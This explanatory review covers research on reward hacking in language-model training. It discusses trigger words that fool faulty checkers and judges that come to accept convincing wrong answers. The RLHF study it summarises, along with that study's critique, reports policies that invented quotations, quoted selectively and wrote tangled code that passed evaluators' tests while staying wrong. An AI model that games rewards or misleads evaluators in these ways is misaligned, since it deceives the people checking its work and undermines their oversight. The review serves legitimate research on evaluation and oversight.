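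The four examples do not fit the rule Gupta and Joshi use to summarize the result, that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The product is closest to zero for "let me verify", which did no harm, but its absolute value is largest for "to the result", which did far less harm than "reason step by". Counting the sign does not put the triggers in order of harm either, because "let me verify" has a negative product and did less damage than either trigger with a positive product. Conditional advantage and frequency are better treated as two separate conditions. Each trigger also had only one training run, and 18 of the 51 runs hit a time limit before their planned 300 steps.

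Biologists have a formula for a similar process. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next, also holds for a model in training. For any property that an output either has or lacks, the change in its frequency over one update is

Δf = Cov(ω, s) = f · (average ω among outputs that have it − 1)

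where f is the frequency before the update, s is 1 for outputs with the property and 0 for the rest, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability. If a phrase occurs in 5 percent of outputs, and an update makes those outputs 10 percent more likely on average, its frequency rises to 5.5 percent. A phrase that never occurs cannot spread at all.

The equation does not require the reward to depend on the property. A phrase that merely tends to accompany right answers becomes more common as right answers do. If the checker also approves wrong answers containing that phrase, a rare trigger starts to become more common in this way. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice sums accompanied by a user's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness, but training changed how readily the model followed wrong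 suggestions, and the equation's estimates closely matched the change.

### How common a trigger becomes

One idealized form of training has an exact solution. Suppose the policy π maximizes its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original policy π0. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, setting the derivative of this objective to zero for each output y gives

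log π(y) = log π0(y) + R(y)/β + constant

where R(y) is the reward and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work published in 2005 and 2007. Comparing two outputs removes the constant. So if outputs with a trigger earn ΔR more than otherwise similar outputs without it, training changes the odds of the trigger as follows:

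odds after training = odds before training · exp(ΔR / β)

If a trigger occurs in 5 percent of outputs, its odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If it adds 0.3 to the reward and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, to about 1.06, and the trigger ends up in about 51 percent of outputs. With β at 0.05, it would end up in more than 95 percent. A trigger that starts in 0.1 percent of outputs would reach only about 2 percent with β at 0.1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that as β shrinks towards zero, any advantage in acceptance eventually outweighs the penalty for moving away from the original model.

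Random error gives a trigger no such advantage. An evaluator that approves wrong answers at random does so equally often with and without the trigger, so ΔR is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the trigger stays at 5 percent. The trigger might still spread if it happened to accompany right answers, but the random error would not be the cause.

The calculation changes for right-or-wrong verdicts, because a right answer already earns the full reward of 1 and a trigger adds nothing to it. The solution then multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor. Suppose the original policy gives 20 percent right answers and another 10 percent wrong answers that contain the trigger. With a very small β, almost all outputs fall into those two groups, still in the ratio of two to one, so accuracy levels off near 67 percent, a plateau like the one with "Certainly".

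The solution cannot produce a collapse, because right answers always earn the highest reward available and their share therefore never falls below where it started. Yet "python" took Qwen from 20.6 percent to 0.6 percent. One likely reason is that the solution treats each output separately, while a real update changes parameters that affect all of them, so penalizing failed attempts at a sum can make successful attempts rarer too. Probably nothing held the policy near its starting point, either. Egashira and colleagues used the training library TRL and list no KL penalty among their settings, and according to TRL's *grpo trainer* documentation, β defaults to 0.

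### A lower error rate that did more damage

The near-miss checker accepted wrong answers both above and below the right one. Egashira and colleagues also tested checkers that accepted near misses on only one side. A one-sided checker accepts only some of the wrong answers that the two-sided checker accepts, so its false positive rate at the start of training was lower. The final results were still worse, especially for OLMo, where training could collapse instead of reaching a plateau.

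This happens because a policy that is unsure of the exact sum is safest aiming near the middle of the range the checker accepts. If the checker accepts anything between 71.7 and 87.6, the middle is also the right answer. If it accepts only 79.6 to 87.6, the middle is about 83.6, so a policy that aims there learns to overestimate, even though the narrower range includes fewer wrong answers.

An error rate measured before training would therefore have ranked these two checkers in the wrong order. It would also have greatly understated the danger from a rare trigger, because the rate depends on what the policy writes when it is measured. Length was hard for the models to exploit as a trigger. When the checker accepted every response within a certain length range, its false positive rate mostly stayed below 30 percent and training was only delayed. The exceptions were wide ranges and those around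 300 tokens (words or word fragments), about the length that responses reach anyway under the exact checker.

The same fault can also be harmless for one policy and disastrous for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during the experiment, and it learned as well as it would have with no fault. But it did worse than the base models when the trigger was "Certainly", and it collapsed when the checker accepted near misses, unless they were within 0.01 percent of the right answer.

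### Unreliable triggers and an occasional exact checker

Egashira and colleagues then made the triggers less reliable. When "python" earned approval only 80 percent of the time, both models learned much more slowly, but neither collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, but began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word earned approval half the time, both models ignored it and learned almost normally.

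The rewards may explain this. A "python" response that contains no answer earns 0.8 on average in one case and 0.5 in the other, while an honest attempt earns the policy's current accuracy on average. A policy that can reach 85 or 90 percent accuracy therefore eventually earns more by attempting the sum, whereas attempting the sum could never earn more than a word that always works.

Developers who have an exact checker that is too expensive to use at every step might use it for some steps and a cheaper one for the rest. In the experiment, using the exact checker on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but the trigger "python" still caused a collapse, only slightly more slowly. Using the exact checker on every second step prevented the collapse. These results match those for unreliable triggers, since a wrong answer containing "python" earns an average of 0.9 with one exact step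 in ten and 0.5 with one in two.

Even when accuracy recovered, the policy usually kept using the trigger, and the faulty checker still ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. A right answer that begins with "Certainly" gets full reward from both checkers, so neither discourages the word. Once every response contains the word, the faulty checker gives them all the same reward, and the policy learns only from the steps that use the exact checker. If a developer removed the exact checker at that point, the remaining one would accept everything the policy writes.

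### Whether the results extend beyond arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. However, these results come from one easy task and from faults that the researchers chose. Real checkers have several faults at once, many of which depend on the question, and their combined effect can be hard to predict. When the researchers made the checker both reject English and accept "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from using the word, and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

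In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) injected errors into a more realistic evaluator. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions and to answer health questions, with a larger Qwen model grading its responses against written criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 to the score when it found a single chosen feature, such as particular words, blessings, self-praise or a set layout. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between step 68 and step 478. The researchers suspect that in the other two the feature was too rare for the policy to discover.

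They also used an odds ratio to measure how strongly each feature was associated with task success over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses. On each task, exploitation began earlier when the ratio was higher. In the instruction task, ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 corresponded to starts at steps 116, 301 and 478. This is weak evidence because there are only three cases per task, but it agrees with the arithmetic results on conditional advantage.

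The results differ for features that were correlated with failure. In the arithmetic experiment, such triggers disappeared if they were rare, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the policy exploited even the feature with a ratio of 0.53, though it took longer to do so. Their longer training may be part of the reason, since the arithmetic runs with three-word triggers lasted at most 300 steps. The form of the reward probably matters too. Once an arithmetic policy has learned to give right answers, a trigger can't increase its reward, but a bonus on top of a graded score increases the reward however good the response is, and the odds then grow by exp(ΔR/β).

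The damage was also less complete than with "python", but it could still leave the model worse than before training. The original model scored 42.8 on a benchmark of health questions. Training it without the bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training it with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score to 36.1.

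## Language-model judges that come to accept convincing wrong answers

Researchers built faults into the evaluator in the arithmetic and rubric experiments, but ordinary language-model judges have faults that nobody put there. A judge without an answer key can accept a wrong answer because it looks right. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts and measured what happened to its wrong answers.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

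The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers, with brief working, to each of 128 problems. It then scored each answer from 0 to 1 under instructions to grade strictly, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. The update favored accepted answers over rejected answers to the same problem.

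Zhou measured accuracy by comparing the model's answers with the dataset's answer key on 1,319 separate test problems. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward, so the model could not exploit it.

Over three runs, the judge's average pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the model's actual accuracy stayed near 0.20. Much of the gap between pass rate and accuracy existed before training, because the untrained model already accepted 65 percent of its own wrong answers. Training widened it from 0.51 to 0.74. In the run that Zhou reports in most detail, the judge still accepted about 96 percent of right answers, but its discrimination between right and wrong answers fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

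To test whether the training method itself made answers look better regardless of the reward, Zhou repeated the procedure but rewarded answers for matching the key. The gap then changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval. Because such short training raised accuracy only slightly even when correct answers were rewarded, flat accuracy under the judge's reward is weak evidence that the judge prevented learning.

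When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the acceptance rate of wrong answers rose from 54 percent to between 75 and 82 percent in three of five runs and did not increase in the other two.

### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

Let acc be the policy's accuracy. The judge passes right answers at the rate 1 − FNR and wrong ones at the rate FPR, so

pass rate = acc · (1 − FNR) + (1 − acc) · FPR

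Subtracting acc from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − acc) · FPR − acc · FNR ≤ 1 − acc

The untrained model had an accuracy of 0.209, and the judge had an FPR of 0.651 and an FNR of about 0.036 on its answers. The gap was therefore 0.791 · 0.651 − 0.209 · 0.036, or about 0.51. The gap reaches its maximum of 1 − acc when the judge accepts everything.

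Zhou describes this ceiling as falsifiable. If accuracy and pass rate come from the same set of answers, however, the ceiling follows from arithmetic and no experiment could violate it. It is a real prediction only when it uses the accuracy from before training, because it then assumes that training does not make the policy less accurate. These are Zhou's results in four settings:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Ceiling | Gap after | Wrong answers accepted after |
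|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The accuracy of 0.20 was artificially low because Zhou turned off the model's thinking mode and told it to return only a final answer and a brief trace in a fixed format. The same model solved 93 percent of the problems when it could reason. Zhou suppressed the reasoning deliberately, to create many wrong answers without changing the task, so a gap of 0.74 is not typical of grade-school maths. With full reasoning, the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13 because there were few wrong answers, though the judge in the table's third row still accepted more than half of them.

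Low accuracy also occurs naturally on hard tasks. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model solve recent programming problems with full reasoning, and about 30 percent of its programs were right. Without any training, the same model then judged 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou kept one that it scored highest. Choosing this program instead of a random one raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

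### Wrong answers that convince other judges

In self-training, the judge changes along with the policy, so a higher pass rate might only mean that the judge has become more lenient. Zhou therefore gave the trained policy's wrong answers to the original judge. On a subset of 128 problems, the original judge accepted 89 percent of these wrong answers, compared with 65 percent of those from before training. The number of wrong answers had barely changed, but the accepted ones had become shorter on average, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic.

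Models not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57 percent, up from 48 percent, and Qwen3-14B accepted 77 percent, up from 57 percent. A panel that required three model families to agree still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about two independent judges.

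It is unclear how much of the increase comes from presentation. The measure Δ keeps the wrong answer fixed, but Zhou's policy could change its answers as well as its working, such as by replacing an absurd number with a believable one. Models that write better may make more believable mistakes even without training against a judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from strong ones.

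A policy can exploit a judge on new problems only if something it learned carries over from earlier ones. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge used in training accepted the model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the model had memorized each rewarded answer for its own question. The form of answers did carry over. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A policy that writes out its working can vary the form of its answers much more than one that gives only a name or date, which may be why Zhou's policy could fool its judge on new problems.

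### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then varied how the judge reached its verdict. Telling it to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain had little effect, and it still accepted 71.9 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers. In the commit-first test, the judge still saw the policy's answer but had to begin by writing "My answer:" and its own result. The software accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The acceptance rate for wrong answers fell to 1.2 percent, or about one answer on the 128 test problems. The judge's own answer was right 97 percent of the time.

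So the judge could solve the problems, even when shown a wrong answer. It failed when it scored the policy's answer without having its own to compare it with. Zhou calls this anchoring, meaning that the judge's verdict shifts towards the answer it is shown.

The test is the best causal evidence in the study, because the judge and the task stayed the same and the policy's answer remained visible. But it made two changes at once. The judge wrote its own answer first, and an exact match then decided the verdict instead of the judge. If a judge had solved the problem correctly and then been swayed by a fluent argument, the verdict would not have changed.

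The ordinary judge may also have had no chance to solve the problem before scoring. Its output was limited to 256 tokens, and the required format put the score before the explanation. If the prompt that told the judge to solve the problem used the same format, the judge probably gave a score before doing any calculation. The 71.9 percent would then reflect a skipped calculation more than a biased one. Letting the judge write its own answer before choosing a score would help separate these explanations.

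Letting judges reason before they decide does not seem to be enough, though. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models reason step by step before judging other models' answers. Nobody had trained the answering models to please these judges. On average, each judge overstated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. The judges were generally less accurate on wrong answers than on right ones, even for questions they had answered correctly themselves.

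### Why an independent answer limits the error

Let S be the judge's own answer. Under the exact-match rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if S is the same wrong answer. That can happen only when the judge has made a mistake, so

FPR = P(S matches the policy's answer | that answer is wrong) ≤ P(S is wrong | the policy's answer is wrong)

The right-hand side is 1 minus the judge's solving accuracy on those problems, so the bound is 7 percent for a judge that solves 93 percent of them. The measured rate was closer to 1 percent, because when the judge makes a mistake, it usually gets a different wrong number than the policy did.

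The inequality holds even if the policy's answer influences S, but independence stops the policy from raising the bound. If the judge never sees the policy's working, that working cannot reduce the judge's solving accuracy, and the presentation effect Δ is zero. A judge that commits to its own answer first with the policy's answer in view lacks this guarantee, although its 97 percent accuracy suggests that the influence was small. Zhou also tested a judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's response, and it accepted 97 percent of right answers and about 1 percent of wrong ones on the full test set.

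A blind judge behaves like an answer key with some wrong entries. The policy can no longer gain by arguing better, but it could still gain by learning the judge's habitual mistakes, especially if the policy and judge are similar models. That did not happen in Zhou's short experiment, where the blind judge's verdict was the reward and none of about 380 wrong answers passed in three runs. This reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed about the same.

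Committing to a solution first works only if the judge can solve the task. On the programming problems, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Lin and colleagues found a similar limit when they gave each judge its own earlier answers as a reference. On difficult multiple-choice questions, this beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions. A judge whose own answer is wrong may also reject a right answer because the two differ.

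Exact matching also requires an answer that software can compare, so it can't grade essays or most advice. Zhou leaves open how to extend the method to such tasks, and treats debate between models as a separate remedy.

### Which judges give way most

Zhou's main experiment used the same model as both policy and judge, so it could not separate the effect of the policy's ability from that of the judge's. One theory is that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly and how far a policy exploits its judge. Another is that the judge's own ability matters most. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared these theories with a crossed design, which pairs the same policies with different judges.

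The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote out their working and initially solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 unseen GSM8K problems, respectively. They were trained against eight fixed judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 policy–judge pairs. The judge read the problem and the solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes". Training used GRPO with no KL penalty.

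Wang measured discrimination by the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Chance level is 0.5. The table shows 7 of the 12 pairs, with acceptance and accuracy on the unseen problems before training and after 150 steps:

| Judge | Policy | AUC before | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
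| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, but no pair's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points at any stage. With the OLMo-2 1B judge, the gap between acceptance and accuracy reached 0.98. This exceeded Zhou's ceiling of 0.67, which is calculated from accuracy before training, because the policy lost most of its accuracy during training.

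When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points in accuracy. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could have been chance, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve in the judge-rewarded runs. The collapse to 2 or 9 percent can be attributed to the judge, however, because the same policy stayed at about 32 percent when rewarded for correctness.

Accuracy on the training problems was a misleading sign of improvement. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairs because the policy more often gave the answer that was already most likely. Wang checked four of those 11 pairs and found that the most likely answer had not become detectably more accurate.

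The accepted mistakes look ordinary. One problem states that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted the answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the answer-checking program had marked wrong, the first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127 cases and an arithmetic slip in 54. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that did not. Unlike in the arithmetic experiment, where a filter could look for "python", no single word gave these answers away.

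Such mistakes are also easy to reinforce. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that a judge can reward only what the policy produces. A weak maths policy produces fluent wrong solutions from the start, so a judge that accepts them can reinforce them early in training.

To compare how far the judges gave way, Wang divided the rise in each judge's FPR by the largest rise possible:

h = (FPR − FPR before training) / (1 − FPR before training)

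With the 0.5B policy, the Qwen2.5 7B judge's FPR rose from 0.16 to 0.47 (h of about 0.37), and the 1.5B judge's rose from 0.45 to 0.99 (h of about 0.98). Across the 12 pairs, judges with a higher AUC had a lower h late in training (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge had a lower h. But size alone predicted h poorly, because judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters had an h of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

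Two comparisons specified in advance count against the theory that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly the judge comes to accept convincing wrong answers. In one, the 3B judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy. If a larger advantage slowed the change, h should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 with the 3B judge. Instead, it took about 26 steps with the 3B judge and about 90 with the 7B judge.

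Twelve pairs are not enough to settle the question, however. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy, and with only two policies the two theories make similar predictions. The intervals for the difference between their correlations reach zero for both the speed and the depth of exploitation. The pairs also share judges and policies, so they are not 12 independent observations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did (58.5 percent, compared with 61 percent). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about policies that are much more capable than their judges.

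### Judges that reason, on tasks without an answer key

For open-ended tasks, researchers often use a stronger judge to check whether a weaker one is overrating the policy. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions, using a weaker judge to score responses against written criteria. On a separate benchmark, the scores from this judge and a stronger one first rose together. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not explain this divergence.

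*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured a weak judge's mistakes on medical questions. At first, according to stronger judges, about 39 percent of the criteria it newly credited were not met. By the end of training, this share had grown by about 25 percentage points for policies of three different sizes.

The stronger judge can be wrong too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some small judges scored responses directly, and others reasoned first. Policies trained on direct-scoring judges eventually received nearly the highest possible rewards from them but low scores from the large model. This happened with judges of every size, though later with larger ones.

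Policies trained on reasoning judges also earned high scores from the large model, and one did well on a public benchmark that used a different judge. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that this policy had learned to mislead the judges instead of answering well. Adding a warning about the tactic to the large model's instructions did not solve the problem.

The small reasoning judges had learned by imitating the large model's reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained against judges that learned to reason without this imitation fooled only the training judge. The imitation may also have passed on the large model's weaknesses, so that a policy that learned to fool the small judge also learned to fool the large model.

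## Whether RLHF taught models to mislead people: an experiment and its failed replication

Zhou's policy learned to write wrong answers that convinced language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of the same effect on people. Earlier studies had mostly prompted or trained models to mislead, whereas Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect without anyone intending it. After the policy was trained, human evaluators accepted many more wrong answers, while its accuracy hardly changed. Other researchers later examined the code and found that both the policy and the reward model had lacked information they needed, which makes it less clear how far the result applies to ordinary RLHF.

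### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced the four answer options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy chose an option and wrote an argument for it. In the programming task, the policy wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The program counted as right only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

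The experiment involved three rewards:

- The true reward was 1 if the answer or program was correct and 0 otherwise.
- The human reward was the verdict of a person working under a time limit.
- The training reward was an automatic substitute for the human verdict, and the only one of the three that the policy learned from.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and the other was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models. For the programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. This resembled how people checked programs in a pilot study, where evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the correlation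 of 0.63 between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated less strongly with those verdicts (0.49).

The policies were models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The models first learned to imitate example answers, and Wen and colleagues then trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs they chose. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had dismissed candidates who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with every argument. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale,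 and a rating above 50 percent counted as approval. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and none saw the same question twice.

### Comparing the same wrong answers

Wen and colleagues compared false positive rates before and after training using only questions that the policy got wrong both times. Without this restriction, the rate could rise even if the policy argued no better than before. If training taught the policy to answer the easy questions, for example, its remaining mistakes would be on hard questions, where evaluators err more often anyway.

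For the reading task, this restriction holds constant both the difficulty and the answer being defended. Each question has only two options, so a policy that is wrong before and after training has chosen the same wrong answer, and only its argument differs. The change in the false positive rate is then the induced effect Δ, with the rate for the untrained policy's argument as the baseline p0. The programming comparison is less clean because two wrong programs for the same problem usually differ. One may fool evaluators because it is hard to read, or because it correctly handles the simple cases they try.

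These were the results:

| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. On the reading questions that the policy got wrong, evaluators did worse after training than random guessing would. Each false positive rate is based on only about 100 questions. With one verdict per output, the margin of error on the 24-point increase would be roughly 13 points either way, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

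The figures also show whether evaluators simply became more lenient. Let P be the approval rate, E the evaluators' error rate and a the policy's accuracy, all as shares of all outputs. Errors are either approved wrong outputs or rejected right ones, so

approved and wrong = (P + E − a) / 2

approved and right = (P − E + a) / 2

With the general reward model, the approval rate P rose by 9.4 points, the evaluators' error rate E rose by 7.4, and accuracy a fell by 1.8. Approved wrong answers therefore rose by 9.3 points as a share of all outputs, and approved right answers by only 0.1. If accuracy did not change with the task-specific reward model, approved wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8. Here the evaluators got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas in the experiment with the Brazil question, explanations mostly lowered people's threshold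 for accepting an answer.

Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on outputs from the trained policy, so a few gullible evaluators would not explain the change. A lack of effort would not explain it either. Readers used their full three minutes on outputs from both before and after training. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

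As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward and had people evaluate the outputs for 160 of the questions. Accuracy rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the training reward. On the reading task, these policies' arguments often left evaluators unsure, because training had not rewarded the policies for arguing well.

### Fabricated evidence and unreadable code

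Wen and colleagues used the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts to work out how the trained policies had misled them. Before training, the reading policy already invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the policy stuck to its chosen option, its errors of logic were less obvious, and it invented better evidence. In an argument about free access to research journals, it presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with figures for the benefit to the British economy. The evaluator accepted the wrong answer, citing the "statistics in the article". In other cases, the policy selectively quoted real fragments of the passage, which evaluators found hard to detect even when they checked.

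Wrong programs from the trained policy often passed every test that an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the untrained policy typically failed the first. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. For one problem, the untrained policy wrote a short program with a separate checking function, which made its mistake easy to find. The trained policy's program had such tangled loops and conditions that the evaluator relied on their own tests, all of which it passed. It passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the untrained policy's program passed 58.3 percent. The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

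Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Such probes almost perfectly identify flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it in response to a trigger. But on the RLHF-trained policy, the probe did little better than chance. This may be because a policy that learned only to pass two easy tests has no internal record that its program is wrong.

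### Stories missing from training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the experiment's code as a first step toward building on it. On the reading task with the general reward model, they reproduced the main pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They also noticed that each of their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The original untrained policy had already answered B in 88.5 percent of cases.

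One possible reason is that the code cut the text given to the policy to at most 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to determine the right answer. GPT-4o answered no in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. It also answered more than 90 percent of the questions correctly from the full stories, so its assessments are probably fairly reliable.

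The reward models received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, but none of the story. They could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them against the text. This may also explain the fabricated quotations. The policy lacked most of the story and could not quote the missing part, and the reward models could not distinguish invented quotations from real ones. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which do not include the story, but the paper never discusses the omission.

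Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full story.
- Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, replaced Llama 2 as the policy.
- The policy reasoned before answering instead of afterwards, and new instructions told the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story.

Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52 to about 50 percent. The training reward also rose, so reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions.

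To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the story again, completely from the reward model and mostly from the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But reward hacking, which they defined as training reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. This conflicts with their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Either the new base model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it, and they did not test which.

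That definition of reward hacking is also narrow. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at 50 percent would not meet it, even if its arguments were getting steadily better at misleading people. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance on 250 questions.

### The reply and the limits of the critique

The first version of Chandna and colleagues' critique, posted in December 2025, included a reply from the original researchers. They said that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to imitate flawed supervision. They argued that the deception was still unintended because they had not prompted the policies to deceive people, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They said they had withheld the story because people with little time cannot check every argument against a long text, and that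 earlier experiments on supervising AI had also hidden the passage from judges. They added that training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

The comparison with people under time pressure is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the experiment had the passage for three minutes, so they could look up a quotation, but the reward model could not. The judges in one of the earlier experiments lacked the passage, but they had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. The reward model was therefore a worse evaluator than either group. The policy's missing text is even harder to justify as a model of human supervision, because an evaluator's lack of time does not prevent the policy from reading the story.

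The evaluators' extra mistakes were induced errors whether or not the developers intended the deception, so intent also matters less than it seems to in this dispute. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and nothing in their critique casts doubt on its results. They object to treating the experiment as typical of RLHF. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback.

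The replication covered only one of the three settings, reading with the general reward model. The replicators expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, since it never received the story either, but they did not rerun that setting.

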